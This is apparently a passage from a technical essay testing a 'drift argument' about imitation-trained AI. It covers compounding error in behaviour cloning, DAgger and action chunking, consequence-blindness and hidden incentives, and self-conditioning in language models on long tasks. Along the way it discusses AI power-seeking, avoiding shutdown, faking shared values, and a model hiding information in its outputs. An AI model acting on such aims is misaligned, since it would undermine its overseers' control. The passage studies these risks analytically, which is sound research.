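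It also matters which people a system imitates. In the discussion of Cohen and Hutter's preprint, a commenter named Geoffrey pointed out that some extremists want mass death. The reply was that such groups are unlikely to train the most powerful models, and that leading models imitate people in general, most of whom would never cause extinction. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a prompt can evoke a very specific type of person from the training text, not necessarily a kind one. A group that could not afford to train a leading model might still be able to write such a prompt.

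## How small copying errors accumulate

A delivery robot that copies its drivers correctly 99% of the time could still spend more than a third of a 100-step trip off course. After one mistake puts it in a situation the drivers' recordings don't cover, it is more likely to make another. Researchers call this *compounding error*, and it is the mechanism behind the first premise of the drift argument, that an imitator's own errors carry it into unfamiliar states.

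### The classical bound

Most supervised learning assumes that a system will meet the same kind of examples in use as in training. If a program mislabels one photograph, the next photograph is unaffected. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption and derived a limit on how much harm can result.

Let T be the number of steps in a trip, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the clone's error rate in the demonstrator's situations, meaning the average probability that it chooses a different action from the demonstrator. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. If the error rate is the same at every step, the clone makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. At worst, it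 is then lost for good and pays the full cost of that step and every later one, which is T − t + 1 steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹

This sum has T terms, none larger than Tε, so it can't exceed T²ε. Doubling the length of a trip can quadruple the total error, because the robot has twice as many chances to go wrong and each mistake can affect up to twice as many remaining steps.

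When ε is very small, the sum comes to only about half of T²ε. But ε is an average over the T steps, so the total can reach T²ε if the mistakes all come at the start. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a clone could have a 10% chance of getting the first move wrong and then copy perfectly for as long as it stayed on the demonstrator's path. If a wrong first move ruined all 100 steps, the expected number of ruined steps would be 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals T²ε.

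Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes can be as high as

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

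This formula applies, for example, to the task of writing 0 and 1 alternately. A clone can learn to write the opposite of the last symbol. If it slips once and writes 0 after 0, every later symbol will be wrong for its position until a second slip corrects the sequence. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the term (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹ is about 0.817, and the formula gives 50 − 45.8 + 0.5, or about 4.7 mistakes. If mistakes didn't spread, the clone would make only Tε = 0.1 on average.

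These are worst cases, and a real clone may do much better. Rajaraman and colleagues note that in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth, behaviour cloning performs perfectly after a single demonstration. The example shows how badly a policy with a given error rate could do, but it doesn't show that cloning would produce such a policy. However, Rajaraman and colleagues constructed other problems in which every learning method does worse than the expert by an amount that grows with T², even if it can question the expert along the way. In these problems the learner sometimes reaches states it has never encountered, where it has no information about what the expert would do or where its own actions would lead.

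### How much recovery helps

The derivation assumed that a lost robot stays lost. To see how much this matters, suppose that at every step the robot is either on the path or off it. On the path, it has a 1% chance of slipping off. Off the path, it has some chance r of getting back. If pₜ is the probability that it is off the path after step t, then

pₜ = (1 − r)pₜ₋₁ + 0.01(1 − pₜ₋₁)

Adding up these probabilities over a trip that starts on the path gives the average number of steps spent off it.

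| Length of trip | Steps off path with no recovery (r = 0) | Steps off path with r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 steps | 37 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 steps | 901 | 47 |

With r = 0.2, the robot takes five steps on average to get back on course. It slips about once every 100 steps, so it spends a little under 5% of a trip of any length off course. Without recovery, it is almost certain to get lost on a long enough trip, and it then stays lost until the end.

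Consider a robot on a 100-step trip that has a 1% chance of slipping off course at each step and, once off course, a 20% chance of returning at each step. A robot that never recovered would need an error rate below 0.1% to do as well. Here, a modest ability to recover helps more than a tenfold reduction in copying errors.

### DAgger

A clone can't learn to recover from demonstrations in which nothing goes wrong. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the missing examples by letting the clone make its own mistakes:

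1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the clone trains on the recordings.
2. The clone performs the task while a computer records the situations it gets into.
3. The demonstrator supplies the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The clone trains again on all the examples collected so far.
5. The process repeats from step 2, and at the end the engineers keep the version that performs best on a validation test.

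In early rounds, the demonstrator can also take control part of the time, because a poor clone acting alone might fill the training data with situations that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one version of the clone has an extra penalty of at most uTε, plus an amount that does not grow with T. ε measures the clones' errors in the situations they themselves got into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

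In the proof, the clone drives the first part of a trip and the demonstrator drives the rest. Letting the clone drive for one more step adds at most u if it does something the demonstrator wouldn't have done, and nothing otherwise. On average the two differ with probability ε, so each extra step adds at most uε. Going from a trip driven entirely by the demonstrator to one driven entirely by the clone takes T such steps, so the total added is at most uTε.

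Suppose the robot rolls onto a lawn and a driver would need three steps to bring it back. Then u is about 4, counting the wrong step itself. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, uTε is 4, whereas T²ε is 100. But if one wrong move could drop the robot into a canal, where no driver could rescue it, u could be as large as T, and the guarantee would be no better than the one for ordinary cloning. The theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex penalty, which neural networks generally lack.

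The team tried DAgger on two video games, using no reward in either. In Super Tux Kart, the player steers a kart round a track that floats in space. A clone trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles, where it had never seen a jump. DAgger's early clones got stuck there too, but the demonstrator could then supply the right action, and later versions learned to get free.

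DAgger is still used, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard way to reduce compounding errors. Its main drawback is that someone has to keep supplying the correct actions for the situations the clone encounters, which can be expensive or impossible.

### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning alone can sometimes avoid quadratic growth. Their result concerns the logarithmic penalty, −log π(a | o), that engineers already use to train most clones and language models. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

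8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where n is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among, and R is the highest total reward possible in one attempt. The length of the task doesn't appear.

Suppose training selects from a million policies, a delivered meal earns 1 point, and δ is 0.05. The limit is then about 140/n, so 14,000 demonstrated trips would bring the clone's delivery rate within one percentage point of the driver's. The same number of trips is enough whether each takes 100 steps or 1,000, although longer trips supply more recorded actions.

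The proof considers whole trips instead of separate steps. Until the clone first disagrees with the demonstrator, both have faced the same situations, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere on the trip is the same whichever of them is driving. Training with the logarithmic penalty limits this chance, and the loss from a disagreement is at most R. The classical bound instead starts from an error rate of ε per step. Over T steps, the chance of an error can then be as high as Tε and the resulting loss as high as T, which gives a bound of T²ε.

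The result depends on three assumptions. The available policies must include the demonstrator's own. The clone must use the same rule, or at least shared parameters, at every step, because learning a separate rule for each step would take more data as T grew. The total reward must also have a fixed ceiling. If every step could earn a point, R would equal T and the shortfall could grow in proportion to T. Linear growth is still better than quadratic growth, and is comparable to DAgger's guarantee when mistakes are easy to undo.

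The guarantee is weaker for demonstrators who vary what they do, as human drivers and writers do. The main part of the shortfall then shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. Foster and colleagues also tested clones of reward-trained experts on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With the number of demonstrations held constant and the total reward scaled to a fixed range, the clones did no worse on longer tasks.

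Sometimes no available policy matches the demonstrator. A driver may react to a car horn that the robot has no microphone to hear, or a small language model may have to copy a much larger one. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that the gap between model and demonstrator can then grow with the length of the sequence, even when some available model would have stayed close throughout. In the worst case, no training objective that adds up a penalty for each token can avoid this. Other methods can in principle, but they require impractical amounts of computation. Language models may also make more mistakes when their context already contains some of their own, which is called self-conditioning.

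### When errors grow exponentially

The result on logarithmic penalties depends on a clone often matching its demonstrator exactly. A clone can do this when it chooses between left, right and straight on, or between tokens. But a steering angle can take any value, and a clone that turns 12.31 degrees where the driver turned 12.30 has not matched the driver exactly.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that such small differences can matter a great deal even in stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially. In some of these systems, even when the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably, any clone that does the same performs exponentially worse in use than on the demonstrations as the number of steps, T, increases. For a sense of scale, an error of 1 millimetre that grew by 10% at every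 step would reach nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

The proof uses two possible worlds that respond differently to the same actions. Each has its own demonstrator, whose policy keeps that world steady but would destabilise the other. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell which world they came from. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, because both settle down on their own, but it would be a poor copy of either demonstrator. A clone that matches the demonstrations well will therefore destabilise at least one of the worlds. In a simulation of a system like this, random actions at first produced larger errors than the learned policies, but their errors didn't build up, and they eventually did better.

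The problem is worse if the system is not stable by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can always avoid exponential growth in errors. But they also proved that ordinary cloning works with only limited compounding if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover the area around the expert's usual path.

### Acting in chunks and adding noise

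Robot engineers already used two methods that can limit the growth of copying errors. One is *action chunking*, in which a policy plans several actions at once and carries them out before using new observations. The other is collecting demonstrations that stray from the ideal path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that each method prevents errors from growing exponentially under certain conditions.

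Chunking works if the system is stable by itself and the chunks are long enough. A robot can then do better by looking less often, because a flawed policy that reacts to every deviation can amplify small errors that a stable system would damp if left alone.

For systems that are not stable by themselves, the remedy is to add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the recordings, so that the expert has to correct the errors it causes. The expert must be able to recover from small disturbances but, unlike in DAgger, doesn't have to answer repeated rounds of questions. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data in rounds.

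Later experiments suggest that stability is only part of the reason chunking helps. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested policies that chose a new action at every step but based it on what the robot had observed several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks, single-step policies succeeded 69% of the time, chunked policies 89% and delayed policies 94%. Using an older observation can help because the robot had strayed less when it made that observation. In the smooth systems they analysed, errors over T steps can grow by a factor of about 2ᵀ for a single-step policy, but only about (k + 1)^(T/k) for a policy with chunks or delays of k steps. With T = 20 and k = 10, the factor is about a million for the single-step policy and 121 for the chunked or delayed one.

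Delay did not always match the full benefit of chunking. On a difficult tool-hanging task, single-step clones succeeded 28% of the time, delayed policies 52% and chunked policies 75%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to chunked policies learning to predict each action from several different moments, much like a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel.

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) slightly altered single actions at many points in 12 simulated robot tasks and measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. When the robot carried on with its planned actions, the deviation typically grew quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off. Over 24 steps, most deviations changed too little to count as clear growth or shrinkage. This is milder than the exponential worst case, but the robots also seldom corrected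 the error. Even when a policy could react at every step, the deviation clearly shrank at only 3 to 88 of the points tested in each task, and did not at hundreds of others. Goyal concludes that developers should train recovery explicitly rather than expect ordinary imitation to produce it.

### What the bounds do not measure

These theorems put an upper limit on how much worse a clone does than its demonstrator, or how far it strays, but they don't show whether its behaviour off the path is aimless or directed. After one slip, the clone that writes 0 and 1 alternately gets every symbol wrong until it slips again, even though it is still following its rule perfectly. Mario, stuck against an obstacle, behaves more like William James's iron filings, which stay pressed against a card instead of going around it to reach the magnet. A delivery robot that made one mistake and then kept heading for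 the wrong customer could perform as badly as one that wandered about.

The classical bound also caps the penalty for any step at 1. A robot that spends 50 steps stranded on a lawn can therefore receive the same total penalty as one that spends 50 steps breaking into a courtyard, though only the second is doing anything like seeking power. Compounding error is good evidence for the first premise of the drift argument, but it is not evidence for the second, that nothing organises an imitator's behaviour in unfamiliar states.

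### Recovery by imitation

Engineers were teaching systems trained by imitation to recover from errors long before DAgger. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer a modified Chevy van by watching a human drive. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he pointed out that a person who drives down the middle of the road never shows the network how to return to it after drifting away.

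Pomerleau solved this by generating the missing examples. For every camera image, software made 14 more by shifting and rotating the original, so that the van seemed to be up to 1.25 metres out of place or pointing up to 6 degrees the wrong way. The software paired each new image with the steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for, a fixed distance ahead. After about five minutes of training, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version that only shifted the images sideways. In it, Pomerleau wrote that the extra examples eliminated the problem of the network never learning about situations that require recovery.

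ALVINN and DAgger both taught recovery by copying alone, so imitation does not have to lead to drift. Drift usually comes from gaps in the data, and *Physical AI* similarly advises engineers to look for the causes of imitation failures in data coverage, training choices and changes in conditions, not in supervised learning itself. But complete coverage is hard to achieve. Pomerleau once trained ALVINN on a dirt road with a ditch on the right. When the van drove back the other way, with the ditch now on its left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other, because the shifted images used in training covered errors in the van's position but not a change in the ditch's side.

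What a clone learns from such examples also depends on where the demonstrated recoveries lead. ALVINN's artificial examples always led back to the driver's path, but a driver supplying the correct actions for DAgger could send an off-course delivery robot directly to the customer by a new route.

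## What imitation training rewards and what it leaves unrewarded

The second premise of the drift argument is that imitation training gives a clone no outcome to steer toward in unfamiliar situations. To test this, we can start with how each kind of training updates a policy's weights.

### Two update rules

Behaviour cloning moves the weights in the direction

Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

A common form of REINFORCE moves them in the direction

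Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ), with Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is again the policy's probability of action aₜ after observation oₜ, and Gₜ is the discounted total of rewards from step t onward. The symbol ∇ is the change in the weights that most quickly increases the quantity after it, and Σₜ adds up these changes over every step t of a drive or a text.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning weights each action by Gₜ, the total reward that followed it, so training raises an action's probability in proportion to that reward. Behavioral cloning gives every recorded action a weight of 1, so a driver's ten-minute wrong turn counts as much as a shortcut.

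Cloning and REINFORCE also differ in where the observations come from. In cloning, they come from the recordings, and the policy's actions can't change them. If the driver turned right at the last junction, the robot trains on the view from the right-hand street, even if it would have turned left. In REINFORCE, the policy's own turns determine what it sees next.

### A two-word example

Suppose people write two-word messages, half of which start with A and half with B. The word after A is always C, and the word after B is D or E with equal probability. Let p be the probability that a model starts with A.

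In cloning, the average penalty for the first word is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.20 at p = 0.9. The penalty for the second word can fall to 0 after A but not below 0.69 after B, where the word is a coin toss, so it averages at least 0.35. The model can't lower that minimum by favouring A, because half of the recorded messages open with B regardless of how the model would have opened them.

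Now suppose the model writes the first word itself and a person continues the message. The model earns 1 point if it correctly predicts the person's word, which it can always do after A but only half the time after B. If it writes A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected reward is p + ½(1 − p). Writing A and B equally often earns 0.75 on average, and always writing A earns 1.

If a single weight w sets p through the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and the model already predicts second words as well as possible, then cloning pushes w by ½ − p on average and the reward pushes it by ½p(1 − p). A positive push makes A more probable.

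| Probability of opening with A | Push from cloning | Push from reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.40 | +0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.125 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | +0.045 |

If the model starts to favor either opening, cloning returns it to an even split. The reward keeps pushing it toward opening with A, which earns no points itself but makes the next prediction easier. On a very small scale, the model has learned to change its surroundings to suit its goal.

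### Consequence-blindness

A training signal is *consequence-blind* if it gives an action no credit for its effects on later situations. The term comes from *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), in which the pseudonymous AI researcher janus argues that pretraining on human text is consequence-blind because the text exists before the model makes any prediction about it.

According to janus, consequence-blindness should rule out most of the usual reasons to expect power-seeking. Gathering resources, avoiding shutdown and pretending to share people's values are useful because of what they make possible later. A model that ignores the effects of its actions has no reason to do them as a means to something else, but it might still do them for their own sake or because the people it copies do them.

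Consequence-blind training can still produce a model that thinks ahead. To predict a strong player's next chess move, a model may have to work out how the opponent will reply. Training also adjusts a language model's earlier computations partly to improve later predictions. When a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts a word, it can use results it calculated at earlier words. During training, an error in predicting word 20 can therefore change how the network processes word 5.

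Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this matters by training some models without that credit. In one artificial task, a small transformer received a series of random numbers. Sometimes it had to repeat the latest number, and sometimes it had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten and add up the results. It did best if it calculated the function as each number arrived, before it needed the value. When 30% of the targets were sums, the ordinary model's scaled error was 0.003. A model trained without the credit had an error of 1.03, little better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

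The difference was small on ordinary language for models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Wu and colleagues concluded that calculations useful for the next word mostly happened to be useful for later words too. Calculations made specifically to prepare for later words mattered more in a larger model with 2.8 billion weights.

So imitation can reward a model for preparing to predict a later word, but not for changing which word comes later. In a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, Caspar Oesterheld illustrates the difference with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. In his example, one part of a model predicts the tenth number, 55, and a weaker part must then predict the eleventh. The first part could help by answering 55.0000000000034, hiding the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, so that the weaker part would only have to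 add 34 to 55. But training on recorded sequences never encourages this trick, because the weaker part receives the true 55 from the recording rather than the first part's answer.

### Steps taken for the sake of something else

Some AI safety researchers describe the same contrast in terms of *instrumentality*, the degree to which a system takes steps it doesn't value in themselves to reach something it does value. If a robot is rewarded only at the end of a 20-minute trip, nearly everything it learns to do is such a step. A robot trained by imitation is graded on each move. If it chooses a move ten times a second, a 20-minute recording supplies 12,000 grades, whereas an outcome reward supplies one.

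The single reward leaves the robot free to choose its own methods, including driving through flower beds, while the 12,000 grades leave much less freedom, at least in situations like the recorded ones. One could describe the clone as having the goal of making the move the driver would make in each situation. It achieves that goal as soon as it makes the move, and extra money or computing power would not help.

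Training can reward a system's outputs as means to later results to varying degrees, depending on how developers set up the task. If a language model is rewarded for each word based on the quality of the whole paragraph, its early words become partly a means to later ones. If a system has to search a building for clues before its prediction counts, it may have to learn to get past any guards. Some imitation methods also do this. In one, a generator produces complete pictures and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator could learn to draw people with their hands behind their backs, because hands are hard to draw convincingly.

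Researchers who favour this view expect systems with low instrumentality to fail outside their training data mostly by producing nonsense, rather than by skilfully pursuing a wrong goal. This is close to the drift argument's second premise. But the prediction comes from reasoning about the training signal, and whether it holds depends on what else shapes the finished model.

### When selection brings consequences back

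An update rule that doesn't account for consequences can be part of a larger process that does. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a simple task to show this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A program repeatedly predicted two random numbers, and its penalty was the squared error. Each number had an average of zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero on the next round.

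If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 raises the expected error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25 but cuts the next error on the first number from 1 to 0. Ordinary training almost never produced this strategy, because each update was based only on the present error.

Krueger and colleagues then ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still updated in the same short-sighted way, but in large populations the learners often came to predict worse in the present in ways that made their later tasks easier. Learners that happened to make their own next task easier scored better, so the selection step copied them.

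Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner acts as though the incentive were not there. Adding a selection step can reveal a hidden incentive without changing the penalty. A clone that trains on finished recordings has no such incentive during training, because its predictions can't change the recordings. But developers also compare finished versions by testing them in the world. Even DAgger, which trains a clone on corrections to its own mistakes, ends by keeping the version that does best on a validation test. Choosing the best of eight versions supplies at most three bits of information, so it is weak selection. A process that chose among thousands of versions, over many generations, could have a much larger effect.

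Selection can also enter through the data. Suppose the model in the two-word example generates the messages for its own next round of cloning, and a developer keeps only those whose second word the model predicted correctly. If the messages are evenly split at first, the filter keeps all those that open with A but only half of those that open with B, so two-thirds of the new data opens with A. Cloning on that data raises p to 2/3, and later rounds raise it to 4/5 and then 8/9. Each update is ordinary cloning, but the filter makes the model increasingly favor the opening word that makes the second word easier to predict.

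A further experiment by Krueger and colleagues shows that a short-sighted rule can go wrong even without selection between programs. Programs played a game in which cooperating lost them half a point immediately and gained them one point on the next step. A program that maximises only its immediate reward should never cooperate. Yet programs trained with one standard reward-based method kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A program usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it tended to receive the point from having cooperated before. The training method wrongly credited that point to the current action. These programs were not trained by imitation, but the result suggests that we shouldn't infer a system's behaviour directly from the time horizon its designers intended.

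### Situations without a recorded answer

Suppose someone gives the two-word model a message that opens with F, which no demonstrator wrote. Cloning's sum has no term for what should follow, so the model's training penalty would be the same whether it wrote C, chose at random or wrote something unrelated.

With the delivery robot, too, cloning scores a policy that follows the recorded path the same as one that heads for the customer if both take the driver's action in every recorded situation. Which one training produces depends on the network, the variety of the recordings and which solution the updates reach first.

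This gap counts against the strong reading of the premise. A training signal that never rewards steering toward an outcome doesn't penalise it either, as long as the steering matches the recordings. janus accepts that a training goal with this property does not guarantee a model whose inner workings share it.

One reply is that gradient descent, the usual method of making small improvements to the weights, has to reach a goal-directed planner by steps that each improve prediction. A planner with aims beyond the current prediction would be a complicated solution, and a simpler one might do as well. The other reply comes from *The Scientist AI*, in which Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues set out a design for a predictor without goals, developed at the research organisation LawZero. They argue that a network with random initial weights is very unlikely to have a persistent goal by chance,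 because such a goal requires many coordinated choices. Their design then requires that no update depend on what anyone might want the predictions to bring about, a property they call *consequence invariance*. An update therefore could not favour a goal because achieving it had produced a result someone wanted.

These replies are reasons to think an imitator is less likely to develop a goal of its own. They are much weaker reasons to think it won't reproduce the goals of the people it copies, because reproducing those goals can improve its predictions at every step.

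### Predictions that help to make themselves true

A bank can fail because a trusted forecaster predicts that it will. If training rewarded a forecaster for being right about such events, the forecaster could learn to cause them. Pretraining on old text doesn't create this incentive, because no prediction can alter what someone has already written. Predictions are less clearly separate from the training text when language models wrote that text, and janus warns that more and more of it will come from them.

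In the two-word example, suppose the model must predict messages that it will write itself. If it predicts that it will open with A 70% of the time and then does so, its prediction is correct. It would be equally correct if it predicted 20% and then did that. Accuracy no longer determines how often the model should open with A, so something else has to, and it isn't clear what.

janus also reports that larger models often recognise that they are writing a text and not predicting someone else's, because the text has strayed from how people write. One reader doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration, while another had seen the same thing. If the observation is right, a model trained only on human text could still meet the problem in use, after its own errors had taken it off course.

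Fornasiere and colleagues propose handling self-fulfilling predictions by asking hypothetical questions. People would ask how likely a bank would be to fail if the published forecast were 10%, 50% or 90%, instead of just asking how likely it is to fail. The system would answer each question without learning which forecast led to which result in the real world. They say that getting accurate answers is still an open problem. They are also proposing a new kind of system, and ordinary language models aren't trained this way.

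### The predictor and its characters

A novelist can write a ruthless schemer without wanting the schemer to succeed. A language model can also write characters who have aims, though the model itself may have none. Given a different opening, the same model will write the schemer's rival or a description of the weather. janus distinguishes the *simulator*, the model that predicts how a text continues, from its *simulacra*, the characters and other things it portrays. When a consequence-blind model portrays a power-seeking person, the character's actions are aimed at gaining power for the character, not for the model.

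Fornasiere and colleagues likewise hold that a model of human text has no goals as a predictor but often acts like an agent because it imitates people, who are agents. Developers can make it act more like an agent by adding instructions, software tools or further training.

The update rule still allows a model to learn choices that serve a writer's aim. Suppose the even split between A and B came from two writers. Ann always opened with A because she disliked surprises, and Bob always opened with B. Cloning would still teach the model an even split overall. But if each message carried its writer's name, the model would learn to open with A whenever Ann's name appeared. That choice serves Ann's aim of avoiding surprises, even though no update rewarded the model for making the next word predictable. If A began to lead to surprises, a model that had learned only Ann's habit would still choose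 A, while one that had learned her aim might switch to B.

This makes consequence-blindness hard to test in a language model. Krueger followed up the 2020 experiments in *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023), which suggests fine-tuning a model on the cooperation game with rewards only for the present step. Krueger thinks it would be fairly strong evidence of something malign if the model still cooperated for the sake of the next step. But one reader objected that the model might only be imitating a person who thinks ahead. Another participant suggested testing it on material too strange to imitate, perhaps in an invented language.

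If a model trained to predict text produces a character who empties someone's bank account, the victim loses the money whether or not the model itself wanted it. Whether the model has goals matters more for what happens next. A model without goals has no reason to keep the thief in the story after someone changes the prompt, but the thief may have a strong reason to prevent the change. To carry out a long plan, the character would have to stay consistent from one word to the next, even as the text accumulates the model's own mistakes.

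## How language models fail on long tasks

A language model's mistakes become part of the text it continues, much as a delivery robot's wrong turn changes what its camera sees. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often these mistakes lead to more, and whether a model that repeatedly fails a task does so in the same way each time.

### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

A model may fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, plans badly, or makes mistakes in carrying out a good plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which only mistakes in execution should matter. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

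Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy per turn by checking whether the model had updated its own previous total correctly, so a mistake that carries forward counts once. For example, if "apple" is 12, "chair" is −30 and "river" is 55, the correct totals are 12, −18 and 37. A model that writes 12, −8 and 47 has two wrong totals but has made only one mistake, because −8 plus 55 is 47.

Suppose a model gets every step right with the same probability p and never repairs a mistake. It then has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without error, which is about 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. A test of single steps would barely show this difference in accuracy, which is why Sinha and colleagues think short tests can create the illusion that progress is slowing.

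The real models did worse than this formula suggests because their accuracy fell as they went along. The main tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion weights. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would get through 15 turns without a mistake half the time.

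One possible reason is that models use longer texts less reliably, whatever the texts contain. Another is that a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with answers in the same format. They chose what share of these were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

Even when every answer in the history was correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. But at the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, and this further drop was due to self-conditioning.

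Larger models were more accurate on long tasks, but they were no better at recovering from earlier mistakes. Three models with more than 200 billion weights, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no errors. Their accuracy dropped steadily as the researchers added errors to those turns.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. If a model predicts what is likely to come next, a page of wrong sums is evidence that the next sum will be wrong too. If that is right, the model's errors may have a different cause from the lost robot's. A cloned robot may go wrong on a lawn because its recordings contain nothing like one, while a language model may go wrong after a page of bad sums because it has learned how such pages continue when people write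 them, and imitates them too well.

Something similar seems to happen in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read another team's notes on failed attempts at three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept building on their own earlier mistakes. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one WebShop attempt, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates depend on the researchers' judgement, since it is often unclear which step of such a task was wrong.

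### Why thinking models were different

Developers use reinforcement learning to train "thinking" models to write out their working before each answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned thinking on in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however much of the history was wrong, even when all of it was.

This could be evidence that outcome rewards fix the weakness left by imitation training, which Sinha and colleagues suggest as one possible explanation. Reward for correct answers may make a model depend less on how a text would normally continue. But thinking models also do far more computation before each answer, and they don't see their working from earlier turns because the chat format removes it. The new working didn't refer to earlier answers either, so the model did each sum almost as if it were the first.

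Extra computation alone does not seem to be enough. Ordinary models told to reason step by step still self-conditioned. In another test, one of the Gemma 3 models produced many short answers on each turn and took the most common one. This used about as much text in total as step-by-step reasoning would, but helped only a little.

Hiding old mistakes by showing the same Gemma 3 model only its most recent turns helped it last much longer, without further training. This method suits the running sum because each total depends only on the previous total and the new word, but an agent halfway through a legal case could not safely work without the earlier turns.

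Reward training alone may also not protect a model from self-conditioning. Some Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) turned thinking off in the 8-billion-weight model without changing its weights, by sending a prompt with the thinking section already closed. If Sinha and colleagues switched modes in a similar way, then the models that self-conditioned and the ones that didn't were the same networks with the same training. In that case, reward training might still have mattered by teaching the models to think usefully, but it did not protect them when they had to answer at once.

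A cleaner experiment would teach two copies of a base model to think, one by imitating written reasoning and the other by reward, and then give both the same faulty history and the same amount of computation. If the copy trained by reward resisted self-conditioning and the other did not, the resistance would be due to the reward training.

Telling a model to check its work was less reliable than hiding its past mistakes from it. When told to recheck the total on every turn, the Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks used up the space available for text, and accuracy later fell sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

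Thinking also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. In September 2025, when the paper appeared, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

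### A wrong number that stays wrong

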